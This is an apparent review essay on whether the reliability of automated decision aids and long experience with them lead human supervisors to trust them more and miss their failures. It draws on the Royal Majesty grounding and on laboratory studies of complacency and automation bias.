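# How system reliability and long experience affect trust and performance with automated decision aids outside healthcare

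## The claim and the concepts needed to test it

Automated systems now do much of the monitoring, calculating and steering that people once did on ships, in cockpits and in control rooms. The people who remain supervise them. Some of these systems, such as autopilots, act on their own. Others are decision aids, which alert a person to something or recommend a judgement or action, and leave the rest to the person. A well-known claim in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, is that the more reliable an automated system is and the longer someone has worked with it, the more they trust it and the fewer of its failures they catch.

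The claim sounds like common sense, and accident reports seem to support it. It combines several claims, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the rest.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. At about 22:25 the next evening, it ran aground on a shoal ten miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was injured, but repairs and lost revenue cost about $7 million. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

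The ship's autopilot followed a programmed track and took its position from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the antenna cable had separated enough for the receiver to lose its satellite data. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, as the cruise line had set it up to do, and estimated the ship's position from heading and speed, with no correction for wind or current. Over the next day and a half, an east-north-easterly wind pushed the ship steadily off its track. The receiver had chirped for one second and displayed "SOL" and "DR" in small letters on its screen, but it was in the chart room behind the main console, and the installer had not connected its external alarm. The autopilot's manufacturer also had not programmed the autopilot to read the flag that marked the incoming data as invalid.

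One loud alarm should have caught the problem. It was set to sound whenever the GPS position and the autopilot's own dead-reckoned position differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also dead reckoning, both positions came from the same gyrocompass and speed log, so they matched and the alarm stayed silent. On the master's orders, the officers also plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart showed the same position.

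The ship had a separate, apparently working receiver for Loran-C, a radio navigation system with transmitters on land. The second officer testified that he regarded it as a backup in case the GPS failed and did not use it to verify the GPS. The navigator and the chief officer said they had occasionally compared the two. The chief officer recalled a gap of about one mile on the last afternoon, which is hard to reconcile with an error that had been growing for more than a day. The NTSB concluded that nobody had deliberately cross-checked the two systems on that voyage.

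By evening there were other signs. The chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes and assumed it was that buoy, although glare kept him from seeing it. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles to the west. His relief, the second officer, never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". When lookouts reported high red lights to port and later blue and white water dead ahead, the second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action.

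The NTSB suggested that the GPS had been so reliable for three and a half years that the experienced officers "may have believed" they did not need a second, independent source of position. This explanation for why they stopped checking is an example of the claim, and the Board had good reason to word it cautiously. The officers' testimony suggested that they thought GPS was superior to the other instruments, but the Board inferred, relying on laboratory research, that this belief led them to drop cross-checks. Its statement of probable cause names the officers' "overreliance" on automation, but also poor training by the cruise line, faults in the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act.

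The simple story doesn't fit this case well, because the GPS on this ship had not been faultless. The crew knew episodes they called "chopping", in which the signal degraded and the radar map jumped about, and these usually set off the loud alarm. Experience had therefore taught them to expect an alarm when GPS data was bad, and they were relying on the alarm at least as much as on the GPS. The cockpit automation researchers Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry had described this pattern in 1980 as a "primary/backup inversion", in which people attend only to the warning that was meant as a last line of defence.

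The second officer, who checked the GPS least, was new to the ship. By his own account, he never used the Loran-C to verify it. He had joined on 1 May and had stood watch alone for less than three weeks, while the chief officer had stood watches on this bridge for 30 of the previous 36 months. One ship cannot establish the effect of long experience, but this one is an odd choice to illustrate it.

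### The claim as a chain

The claim is that a system's reliability and a user's experience with it both raise trust, that users check the system less when they trust it more, and that they miss more of its failures as a result.

*Reliability* here means the share of cases in which the automated system gives the correct output. An *automation failure* is a case in which the system gives a wrong output or misses something it should report. On the Royal Majesty, the failure lasted more than a day and came from the combination of receiver, autopilot and alarm rather than from any one of them. *System experience* is how long, or on how many cases, a person has worked with a particular automated system.

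System reliability and system experience are hard to separate because users cannot see reliability directly. They learn it from a run of cases, or somebody tells them. Experience might therefore matter only because it teaches users how reliable the system is, in which case long experience with a poor system should lower trust. Or it might have a separate effect, through habit and routine, even when users learn nothing new about the system's reliability. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter has to hold reliability fixed while experience grows, as Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo did in experiments on highly reliable systems.

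Higher reliability could also lead people to miss more failures even if trust plays no part. Failures of a very reliable system are rare, and people are bad at spotting rare events during a long watch, whatever they think of the equipment. A finding that people miss more failures of a more reliable system would support a link between reliability and missed failures, but it would not show that trust explains the link.

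### Terms that people run together

*Trust* is an attitude, the expectation that the system will perform well, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. *Reliance* is the behaviour of following the system's output or leaving a task to it. The two often rise and fall together, but they don't have to. An officer who doubts a system may still follow it because there is no time to do anything else, and one who trusts it completely may check it every hour because standing orders require it. Researchers therefore cannot infer that trust rose from a measure of reliance alone, or that anyone stopped checking from a questionnaire.

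*Over-reliance* means relying on a system more than its reliability and the stakes justify, so establishing it requires a standard for how much reliance would have been right. The opposite mistake, leaving a good system unused or ignoring its warnings, is usually called *disuse*.

Complacency and automation bias are the two concepts that researchers confuse most often. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, a doctoral thesis in health informatics, lists "automation-induced complacency", "over-reliance on automation" and "confirmation bias" among the names that researchers have given to much the same thing. A usable distinction is that *complacency* concerns monitoring, while *automation bias* concerns judgement. A complacent person watches an automated system less than is warranted, and so misses its failures or notices them late. A person showing automation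 bias uses a decision aid's output instead of searching for information and weighing it themselves. Three officers and a master who failed to notice two abbreviations on a GPS screen for some 34 hours seem to have been complacent. The chief officer, who used the position display to decide which buoy he was looking at, looks more like a case of automation bias.

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An *omission error* is a failure to act because the system gave no alert. A *commission error* is following a wrong recommendation. Failing to check the ship's position while the loud alarm stayed silent was an omission error. Accepting the wrong buoy because the display put the right one in that spot comes close to a commission error, although the display marked a position and did not strictly recommend anything. A test in which an alarm sometimes fails to sound can produce only omission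 errors, so its results may not apply to an aid that gives bad advice. Linda Skitka and colleagues found both kinds in a laboratory flight simulation with students, published in 1999, which Goddard describes as the origin of the concept of automation bias. Students with an imperfect aid made more errors than students with no aid. Many followed its wrong advice even though they knew the aid was fallible and had contradicting information available.

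*Task expertise* is skill in the underlying work, such as flying, navigating or controlling traffic, regardless of the system used. The Royal Majesty's second officer had been a licensed officer at sea since 1984, so he had eleven years of task expertise, but he had about six weeks of system experience. Calling him either "experienced" or "inexperienced" without saying at what would be misleading. There is reason to expect task expertise and system experience to have opposite effects on trust, because someone with high task expertise has an independent basis for doubting a wrong output, while someone with long system experience may have learned mainly to expect the output to be right.

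The *first-failure effect* means that users perform worse at the first automation failure they encounter than at later ones. It complicates any test of long experience, because someone who has used a very reliable system for years may have seen few failures or none, and a single failure may change how they monitor the system afterward.

### Two meanings of "performance"

When researchers report that reliable automation harms performance, they usually mean that it lowers *failure detection*, the share of automation failures that the user notices in time. "Performance" can also mean *joint performance*, the accuracy of human and system together over all cases, including the great majority in which the system is right.

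Failure detection and joint accuracy can change in opposite directions. If an aid is right in 999 cases out of 1,000 and its user follows it every time, failure detection is zero and joint accuracy is 99.9 per cent. A less reliable aid might keep the user alert enough to catch most of its failures, but the pair might still make more errors in total.

Most of the studies behind the claim measure whether people detect failures. This is a reasonable way to test how well people monitor, since a lapse in monitoring shows only when there is something to catch. But it doesn't show that people would be better off with a worse system, or even that they should check more. Accident reports have the same limitation to a greater degree. Investigators examine the voyage on which the GPS failed, and mention the years in which it steered the ship accurately only to explain why nobody was looking.

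Joint accuracy also does not account for the severity of errors. A ship running aground counts as one wrong case among thousands, the same as a harmless error. When failures are rare but very expensive, joint accuracy can be high even if the risk is greater than any shipowner would accept.

### How the claim became current

Complacency entered the discussion as a word for what had gone wrong in aviation incidents. Pilots applied it to themselves in incident reports, and investigators applied it to crews. These reports are limited as evidence because nobody files one when a crew pays little attention to the autopilot and nothing happens. In 1981 Wiener asked whether complacency was a useful term for air safety at all and called for experiments to find out.

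Experiments followed, notably those in a 1993 paper by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh whose title included the phrase "automation-induced complacency". Accidents provided examples too, such as the 1987 crash of a Northwest Airlines jet that tried to take off from Detroit in the wrong configuration. Its crew had apparently relied on a warning system instead of checking the flaps and slats by hand. Even the navigation instructions for the Royal Majesty's autopilot warned that an officer overseeing a faultless system might lose interest in the task.

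By 1997, laboratory researchers and accident investigators were citing each other's material. The NTSB cited the 1993 experiments when it explained why the ship's officers had monitored so badly, and the grounding is now a familiar example of over-reliance. The experiments and the grounding are not independent confirmations of the theory, because the investigators used it in part to interpret the officers' conduct.

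Reviews then extended the idea to other fields. The one later writers cite most readily is *Automation bias* by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), a systematic review of 74 papers. They focused on healthcare but drew on research from several fields, and they listed experience, trust and confidence among the factors that influence automation bias. A legal paper, *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, relies on their judgement that the effect is "fairly robust and generic" across fields. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a psychology paper on advice from automated systems in hiring, uses the definition from the aviation work, which includes both omission and commission errors.

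The review by Goddard and colleagues supports the claim about reliability and long experience less than its reputation might suggest. Evidence that automation bias occurs in many fields does not show that it grows with reliability or with time on a system. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in a patient safety trade magazine, describes the review's evidence on experience as mixed. Reliance falls as people gain experience and confidence in their own decisions, but growing familiarity with the technology can dull their doubts and lead them to accept wrong information. Some of this conflict may be a matter of wording, because confidence in one's own decisions belongs with task expertise, while familiarity with the technology is system experience. The two findings could therefore both be true. The review also separates the two meanings of performance more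 carefully than many who cite it. It notes that most research on clinical aids finds better performance overall, and that the errors the aids introduce often go unrecognised.

### Is complacency an explanation at all?

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, rejected one of the central terms of this inquiry. Automation-induced complacency was their main example of a "folk model", a popular label that passes for a scientific explanation. They raised three objections to such models. First, they replace one label with another. An investigator might say that an officer missed a failure because he was complacent, then define complacency as overconfidence or self-satisfaction, which are no easier to measure. Second, they cannot be falsified, because the officer is judged complacent if he misses the failure and not complacent if he catches it. Third, people apply these labels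 to situations they were never meant for.

Official reports support Dekker and Hollnagel on that last point. *Complacency*, a post by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, collects examples of official reports using the word. They apply it to a police helicopter crew who began a demanding night flight and passed up chances to land, a pilot who miscalculated his take-off performance, and an organisation's general approach to parachuting safety. None of these examples is about monitoring an automated system, and some of the reports never define the term. Dekker and Hollnagel recommended putting less weight on inferred states of mind and describing what people do.

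Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens answered in 2008 by defending the concepts of situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on around them), mental workload and trust. They cited a large body of experiments and argued that these concepts are distinct from performance, open to falsification, and measurable through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings, with computational models as a supplement. This is a good answer for those three concepts. People can report high trust on a questionnaire and still check often, and that result would count against the chain.

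The objection still applies to complacency, which was not one of the three. The usual definition includes both the cause (too little monitoring) and the effect (missed failures), so inferring the cause from the effect makes the last link of the chain true by definition. Avoiding this circularity requires a separate record of checking, such as where a person looked or which instruments they consulted, and a standard, fixed beforehand, for how often a sensible person would have looked. The officers of the Royal Majesty would probably fail any such standard, because a second receiver on their own ship gave a correct position. The answer is much less obvious in most experiments, because a participant who rarely looks at a system that rarely fails may be dividing their attention well and still miss the failure the experimenter planted.

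## System reliability and missed failures

To test whether people miss more failures when a system is more reliable, experimenters have to plant failures in it. Many have used the method of two experiments from the early 1990s, which the NTSB cited in its report on the Royal Majesty. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) found a large effect when comparing automation of constant reliability with automation whose reliability kept changing, but no statistically significant difference between high and low reliability. Even so, it is now a standard reference for the claim that reliable automation makes people miss failures.

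### The 1993 experiments

Participants ran a flight simulation on a personal computer, with three tasks in separate windows. In the tracking task, they used a joystick to keep a moving target in the centre of a window. In the fuel task, they switched pumps on and off to hold two main tanks at a set level. The third task was to watch four engine temperature and pressure gauges, whose pointers normally wobbled around the middle of the scale. Participants always did the first two tasks by hand, while an automated routine handled the third.

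Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) described the procedure in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, an earlier technical report on the first experiment. Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, the pointer on one of the gauges shifted away from the centre. The automation usually caught the fault, lit a red warning light and corrected the pointer within four seconds. When the automation failed, the green "OK" light stayed on and only the pointer's position showed the fault. The participant then had ten seconds to notice the fault and press the key for that gauge before it cleared.

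The 24 participants, aged 19 to 43, first practised all three tasks by hand for ten minutes. The experimenters then told them that the gauges would be automated and that they should focus on tracking and fuel, but warned that the automation was not completely reliable, so they had to supervise it and catch whatever it missed. These instructions conflicted somewhat, and a participant who paid little attention to the gauges was partly doing as asked.

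Each person completed four sessions of three ten-minute blocks. For half of them, reliability was constant, with the automation catching either 14 of the 16 faults in every block (87.5 per cent) or nine (56.25 per cent). For the other half, it alternated between those two levels from one block to the next. In the last 20 minutes of the final session, the experimenters switched the automation off. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gives the two levels as 88 and 52 per cent, and later writers have repeated those figures. The 88 is rounded, but the 52 is probably a mistake, since no whole number of faults out of 16 comes to 52 per cent.

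People using automation with constant reliability caught 33 per cent of its failures, while those using automation with alternating reliability caught 82 per cent. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten-minute block but did in every later block. When the automation stopped working completely, the constant-reliability group improved but still did worse than the other group.

The 33 per cent score partly reflects the strict ten-second limit. Someone who glances at the gauges at regular intervals and recognises every fault they see would catch a third of the faults by looking every 30 seconds, and a little over 80 per cent by looking every 12 seconds. Real scanning is less regular, and telling a shifted pointer from a wobbling one takes more than a glance. But people with the low score may still have looked at the gauges regularly, though less than half as often as the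 others.

Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in tracking or fuel management. The results therefore give little support to the idea that the constant group spent the time they saved on their other work. The people who caught more failures apparently did so without doing worse on the other two tasks.

### Why constancy might matter

The experimenters had predicted this result from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", a fixed attitude that people form when they first encounter a device and that strengthens each time they encounter it again in the same way. On this account, people settle early on a view of how good the automation is if it performs the same way in block after block, but they keep an open mind and continue to monitor it if they have seen it do both well and badly.

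The number of failures doesn't explain the gap, because both groups averaged 4.5 per block. The alternating group had two failures in one block and seven in the next, while half of the constant group had two in every block and the other half had seven. That leaves the pattern over time, although detection scores cannot show whether people had formed the kind of commitment Langer described or had noticed the automation more because it kept changing.

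The experimenters were surprised to find no significant difference between high and low reliability. Taken at face value, the result means that people whose automation failed seven times in ten minutes were no more alert to failures than people whose automation failed twice. But if the groups were of equal size, only about six people worked at each constant level, so only a very large difference would have been statistically significant. The experiment therefore provides little evidence either way about whether the level of reliability matters.

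Even when people detect failures equally poorly, joint performance depends heavily on how reliable the automation is. If the 33 per cent detection rate applied to both halves of the constant group, person and automation together dealt with about 92 per cent of the faults at the high level of reliability (87.5 plus a third of the remaining 12.5) and about 71 per cent at the low level. The same rough calculation gives about 95 per cent for the alternating group, whose automation was right only 72 per cent of the time on average. Parasuraman and colleagues also found better combined performance in that group, especially after they switched the automation off.

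### Other work as a condition of the effect

In the second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch. They caught nearly all the automation failures, whether reliability was constant or alternating. Reliable automation therefore produced the effect only when people also had other tasks.

Another possible explanation was the screen layout. The gauges had always been off to the side, with the manual tasks in the centre, so busy participants may have missed failures because they were looking elsewhere. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, moved the automated gauge task to the centre, and monitoring was still poor.

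How much other work people have matters, as well as whether they have any. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people supervise several automated displays under both low and high workload. The participants were worse at detecting failures when the workload was high.

Overload alone does not explain why people missed failures. The alternating group had the same tracking and fuel tasks and caught more than four-fifths of the failures. Competing work makes people choose where to look, but where they choose to look depends on something other than the workload.

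### Later tests of the reliability level

The first experiment did not find a difference between high and low reliability, but May, Molloy and Parasuraman reported in 1993 that people caught more automation failures when reliability was lower. Even at low reliability, they did worse than people who monitored the gauges without automation, so less reliable automation did not fully restore their attention.

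Bagheri and Jamieson used the design again in 2004, adding trust ratings and a record of where people looked. They again found that people detected failures less well when the automation's reliability was constantly high. In a related experiment that year, the problem was worse when participants had no explanation for the aid's behaviour. Bailey and Scerbo tested far more reliable systems and also found that monitoring got worse as reliability rose. *Effects Of Automation Reliability And Trust On System Monitoring Performance* (Ferraro, Clark and colleagues, 2018) compared 50 per cent with 90 per cent reliability in a newer version of the flight simulation, over three 30-minute trials. Participants monitored less well at 90 per cent reliability.

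Foroughi and colleagues report the main exception. Their participants watched three displays at once, with reliabilities of 70, 85 and 95 per cent, and failure detection was mostly the same across them. If people had matched their attention to each display's reliability, they should have missed the most failures on the 95 per cent display.

One possible reason, which the study did not test directly, is that people judged the displays as a set and scanned them by a common routine, without tracking the reliability of each. That would matter in a cockpit or control room, where people use many automated systems of different quality side by side. It would also mean that experiments with a single automated task overstate how finely people adjust to reliability.

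Foroughi and colleagues also compared two kinds of automation failure and found that participants failed to notice misses about two and a half times as often as false alarms. A false alarm gives the user something to look at, whereas a miss looks the same as normal operation until somebody checks the underlying information. The automation in the 1993 experiments failed only by missing faults, which is harder to catch, so the detection rates from those experiments are a poor guide to systems that mostly err by warning too often.

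### Rare failures and the single-failure test

A system that misses 12 per cent of faults is the "highly reliable" one in the 1993 design, but it would not last long in an aircraft. The rate of failures per hour shows how odd the simulation was. If *E* is the number of faults per hour that the automation should catch and *r* is its reliability, the number of automation failures per hour is

*F* = *E* × (1 − *r*).

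The participant faced 96 faults an hour. At 87.5 per cent reliability, the automation failed on 12 of them, or one every five minutes. At the low reliability level, it failed on 42. The Royal Majesty's GPS, by contrast, had mostly worked well for years.

The frequent failures in these experiments could distort the results in either direction. They remind people that the system is imperfect, so people might do far worse with real equipment, which fails less often. But they also make missed failures easy to count and, with a ten-second limit, easy to produce. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency could limit performance after a total breakdown even if the automation had been 99 or 100 per cent reliable, but they did not test this.

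In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman tried a more realistic single-failure test, in which the automation worked perfectly for the whole session except once. About half of the participants who were also doing the other flight tasks caught the failure, and fewer caught it when it came late in the session than when it came early. Users of very reliable equipment are in much the same position, since they see a long run of correct outputs before a wrong one.

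This realism makes the test considerably less precise, because each participant supplies one answer, caught or missed, where the older design supplied dozens. If 10 of 20 people catch the failure, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent. The test also measures only the first failure a person meets, so its results include any first-failure effect and cannot show how quickly people would recover afterwards. The lower detection rate late in the session could result from people having seen more evidence that the system works, having watched a screen for longer, or both.

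*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability* (2025) reports a larger test of a single automation failure, with 192 participants in simulated air traffic control. One form of automation highlighted pairs of aircraft that might come into conflict and left participants to resolve the conflicts. A more advanced form resolved conflicts itself. Some participants had one form and others had both.

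A reliable second system helps people supervise the first, provided that the two don't fail together. When the advanced automation failed but the highlighting still worked, people with both noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people with only the advanced automation, and their miss rate was eight percentage points lower. When the highlighting failed at the same time, more people missed the problem, apparently because they had been using the highlights to decide where to look. The Royal Majesty's officers relied on their loud alarm in a similar way.

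### An early null result

Before any of these experiments, Thackray and Touchstone looked for complacency and mostly failed to find it in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (1989). They worked for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which was planning computer aids to warn controllers of possible conflicts. They expected people with such an aid to come to depend on it, search less for themselves, and catch fewer of the conflicts it missed, particularly towards the end of a long session.

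Forty students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. It showed 16 aircraft on two flight paths, each with a small block of text giving its altitude and speed. The students had to spot any two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path and then work out whether they would collide. They also had to report whenever three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude. Half the students had an aid that announced pairs at the same altitude, and were warned that it would occasionally miss one. It missed two, one about 15 minutes into the session and one in the last 10 to 15 minutes.

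The students with the aid caught 35 of the 40 conflicts it missed (two for each of 20 students), and those without an aid caught 36 of the same 40. Everyone in both groups caught the early conflict, and all the ones they failed to catch came in the last half hour. The groups gave similar ratings of their boredom, tiredness and attentiveness.

Response times showed a slightly different pattern. At the first miss, students with the aid took an average of 28.2 seconds to notice the conflict, against 14.1 seconds for those without it, a statistically significant difference. A few very slow students raised the aided group's average. At the second miss, the averages were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, and the difference was no longer significant. The gap narrowed mainly because the unaided students got slower over the two hours, so it is not evidence that one failure taught the aided students to look harder.

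Their aid was also at least as reliable as the better automation in the 1993 design. It missed two of the 24 pairs at the same altitude over the two hours, so its reliability was about 92 per cent. Other differences are more likely to explain the contrast.

| | Parasuraman and colleagues, constant high reliability | Thackray and Touchstone, with aid |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 87.5% | about 92% |
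| Automation failures per hour | 12 | 1 |
| Time allowed to notice a failure | 10 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Other work | tracking and fuel management in other windows | watching the same aircraft for missing altitudes |
| Failures caught | 33% (high and low levels together) | 87.5% |

The students had no separate job that made them look away. Their other duty, finding the three Xs, even kept them reading the altitude numbers that would reveal a conflict. The result therefore agrees with the second 1993 experiment, in which people who only had to watch the gauges did very well.

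The time limit probably matters as well. Students had 90 seconds to respond, so even a slow response could count as a detection, and when everyone in both groups catches the first conflict, the detection score can't show a difference between them. With a limit of 20 or 30 seconds, the aided group's slow responses might have counted as misses, and the paper might have been an early demonstration of complacency.

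### Four causes that usually come together

The level of reliability, its constancy, the rarity of failures and the amount of competing work are four different causes of missed failures. Someone supervising good equipment in service usually faces all four at once, because the equipment is nearly always right, has been equally good for years and may not have failed on their watch, and they have other work to do. A field report that such a person missed a failure therefore can't show how much each cause contributed.

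The experiments partly separate the factors behind missed failures. Competing work has the clearest role, because people detected nearly all failures without it. Constant reliability produced the largest measured difference when average reliability and the number of failures were held equal. However, that result comes from small groups, and its best-known replication is by the same team.

The effects of reliability and of how rarely the automation fails are much harder to separate. When an experimenter raises reliability without changing the number of faults, automation failures also become rarer, so either change could explain May and colleagues' result. Separating them requires changing the number of faults too. For example, 96 faults an hour at 87.5 per cent reliability and about 27 an hour at 56.25 per cent both give 12 automation failures an hour. If people still missed more of these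 failures at the higher reliability, rarity would not explain the difference.

### Telling people what to expect

Researchers can also separate the causes by keeping the automation the same and changing what people expect of it. Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues did this in *Detecting a Single Automation Failure* (*Human Factors*, online 2021, print 2023). Their participants worked on a simulated air traffic control task with automation that detected and resolved every conflict except one.

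The experimenters told participants how reliable to expect the automation to be. The stated reliability stayed the same for some participants and varied for others. The automation failed once, when the participant had been told to expect either high or low reliability. Participants were better at detecting the failure when they expected low reliability.

Neither the rarity of failures nor the automation's actual record can explain that difference, because everyone encountered a single failure after a run of correct outputs, and the record was equally good in both cases. People's beliefs about reliability can therefore affect failure detection on their own. Changing those beliefs might also break the chain. For example, a ship's officer who knows that satellite reception is poor in a certain area could check more there, even after years without trouble.

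However, telling people that the automation is now less reliable not only changes how reliable they think it is but also comes close to telling them to watch it, and participants in a laboratory tend to do what they think the experimenter wants. It is also unclear how long the effect would last. An officer who hears the same warning on every voyage and never meets a failure may well stop acting on it.

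### Losses of reliability that nobody announces

A system can also become gradually less reliable without warning, leaving the user to notice that errors have become more common. Hutchinson and colleagues (2022, 2023) found that people revise their estimates of an aid's reliability with experience, but that these estimates often lag behind its actual reliability. Furuya, Battistel and colleagues (2024), in *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes*, reported similar trouble among people monitoring a simulated robotic arm in virtual reality.

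Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, asked how far an aid's reliability has to fall before people report it. They reanalysed data from an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. In each of 12 scenarios, participants first learned over 60 to 100 cases how reliable the aid was (75 or 90 per cent). Over the next 100 cases, its reliability stayed the same or had dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points. Participants checked each output and were to press a "Failure" button if they judged that the aid had become permanently worse.

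The analysis estimated a threshold, the loss at which the chance of a report reaches 50 per cent. After 100 cases, the threshold was 2.5 points for an aid that began at 75 per cent and 4.6 points for one that began at 90 per cent. After 80 cases, the thresholds were 4.1 and 5.6 points. The difference was reliable at both of these stages, but not after 20, 40 or 60 cases. The thresholds after 20 cases, 18.2 and 15.7 points, mean little because the largest loss in the experiment was 10 points.

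On the face of it, these results support the claim that high reliability dulls people to failure. Tan and colleagues suggest that a good early record sets a stronger expectation, so that people put the first extra errors down to chance. Their own model also allows a kinder interpretation. For the full 100 cases it is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −0.788 + 0.312 × loss, for an aid that began at 75 per cent, and

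ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −2.359 + 0.514 × loss, for one that began at 90 per cent,

where *p* is the chance that a typical participant has pressed the button and the loss is in percentage points. Working out *p* for the three losses in the experiment gives these figures:

| Actual loss of reliability | Chance of a report, aid began at 75% | Chance of a report, aid began at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
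| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

People who began with the 75 per cent aid reported more of the small losses in reliability, but they also reported a loss nearly a third of the time when there had been none. People who began with the 90 per cent aid made such false reports much less often, and the gap between their chances of making a correct report and a false one was wider at both sizes of loss. They were more cautious about pressing the button and better at telling a worse aid from an unchanged one. Because the threshold combines caution and skill, a higher threshold does not necessarily mean that people noticed less.

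Arithmetic may explain part of the skill. When reliability falls from 90 to 85 per cent, errors rise from about 10 to 15 in every 100 cases, an increase of half. A fall from 75 to 70 per cent raises them from 25 to 30, an increase of only a fifth, which is harder to tell from bad luck. Users of a highly reliable system have fewer errors to learn from, but each additional one stands out more.

Part of the decline in the threshold over time reflects more time to press the button rather than growing sensitivity. The model counts whether a person has ever pressed the button by a given point, so the share who have can only rise. With the 75 per cent aid and no loss, the chance of a report rises from about 2 per cent after 20 cases to 31 per cent after 100.

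Both aids in this experiment were less reliable than a ship's GPS, and participants had to check every output and watch for a decline in reliability. In the complacency experiments, people had stopped looking at much of what the automation did. A user who does this has no count of errors to compare with last month's, and could miss a drop in reliability far larger than 5 points.

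## Long experience with one system

Most experiments on reliability compare people who worked with different systems for the same length of time. To test whether long experience makes people miss more failures, researchers need to compare people who are new to a system with people who know it well, while the system stays equally reliable. Few researchers have done this, and their results conflict.

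### A single failure over three sessions

In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) came closest to testing the whole claim, because they examined reliability, experience, trust and monitoring in the same two experiments. The work began as Bailey's doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (2004).

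Bailey and Scerbo had participants fly a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. Some monitoring tasks took more thought than others. The researchers varied the reliability of the automation, up to levels they considered realistic for working equipment, and asked participants how much they trusted it. To see how experience affected detection, they tested whether participants could detect a single automation failure over three sessions.

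People monitored poorly at the realistic levels of reliability, and their monitoring of highly reliable systems kept getting worse with experience. They also did worse on the monitoring tasks that took more thought, and that performance also fell further with experience. Both abstracts describe the impairment as severe without giving detection rates.

The effect of complexity makes sense if experience mainly reduces the effort people put into checking. Even someone who has stopped expecting trouble can notice a plainly displayed failure at a glance. Other failures can be detected only by comparing several values, and people may stop making those comparisons once the system seems reliable.

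These results are the best support for the idea that experience harms monitoring, but they don't show whether people had learned how reliable the system was or had simply fallen into a routine. Telling participants the system's exact reliability at the start would help separate these explanations. If monitoring still declined from session to session, learning about the system's reliability would not explain the decline.

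The role of trust is even less certain. As reliability increased, trust rose and monitoring fell, but reliability could have caused both changes separately. Bailey reported more direct evidence that trust mattered, finding that the people who trusted the automation most monitored it worst. However, Parasuraman and Manzey noted in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that this relationship appeared only when the data from both experiments were pooled.

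Pooling experiments gives a larger sample, which makes a weak relationship easier to detect, but it can also produce a spurious one. If the automation in one experiment was more reliable, participants in that experiment would probably have trusted it more and caught fewer failures just because of that difference. Trust would then correlate with poor monitoring in the pooled data, even if trusting and doubtful people within each experiment had monitored equally well.

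Bailey also found poorer monitoring among people who reported more confidence in automation and more frequent use of it. These reports seem to concern automation in general rather than the simulated aircraft, so the finding is evidence about the habits people bring to a new system, not about the effect of using that system for months.

### Time at the screen

Some of the decline with experience may not be caused by the automation. In Molloy and Parasuraman's 1996 experiment, *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure*, one group did a simple vigilance task, watching a screen for a rare signal. This group too was worse at detecting the signal late in the session.

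The people with the simple task had no tracking or fuel management to distract them, but they still got worse. In Thackray and Touchstone's radar study, students without an aid also slowed down over two hours. A decline within one session is therefore weak evidence that people have come to trust a system too much, because they may be bored or tired.

Bailey and Scerbo partly avoided this problem by using several sessions, with breaks that gave people a chance to recover. If someone starts the third session rested and still monitors worse than in the first, fatigue is a less likely explanation. Boredom with the experiment could still carry over between sessions. A control group that monitored the same displays without automation over the same three sessions would help rule that out.

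Automation seems to add to the ordinary decline. In the full simulation, people looking for a single failure of the automation did worse than people looking for engine malfunctions under manual control.

### More training and more practice

Singh, Sharma and Parasuraman found in 2001 that up to 60 minutes of training did not reduce complacency. Practice might be expected to help, because people should have more attention left for the gauges as tracking and fuel management become easier.

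Singh, Tiwari and Singh varied both training length and automation reliability in an experiment with 120 non-pilots. After ten minutes of manual practice, each participant trained for 30 or 60 minutes on a flight simulation with automation of low, moderate or high reliability. They then had to detect automation malfunctions over two sessions. Constant high reliability increased complacency.

The longer training gave people twice as much experience with the automation before the test. They should have done worse if experience dulls monitoring, or better if practice frees up attention. Singh, Tiwari and Singh report neither effect in their summary of the results. But an extra half hour is a weak test of both ideas, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

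People who used automation with constant high reliability rated the work as less demanding after the sessions than before. If they had spare attention by then, they apparently did not use enough of it to monitor the automation.

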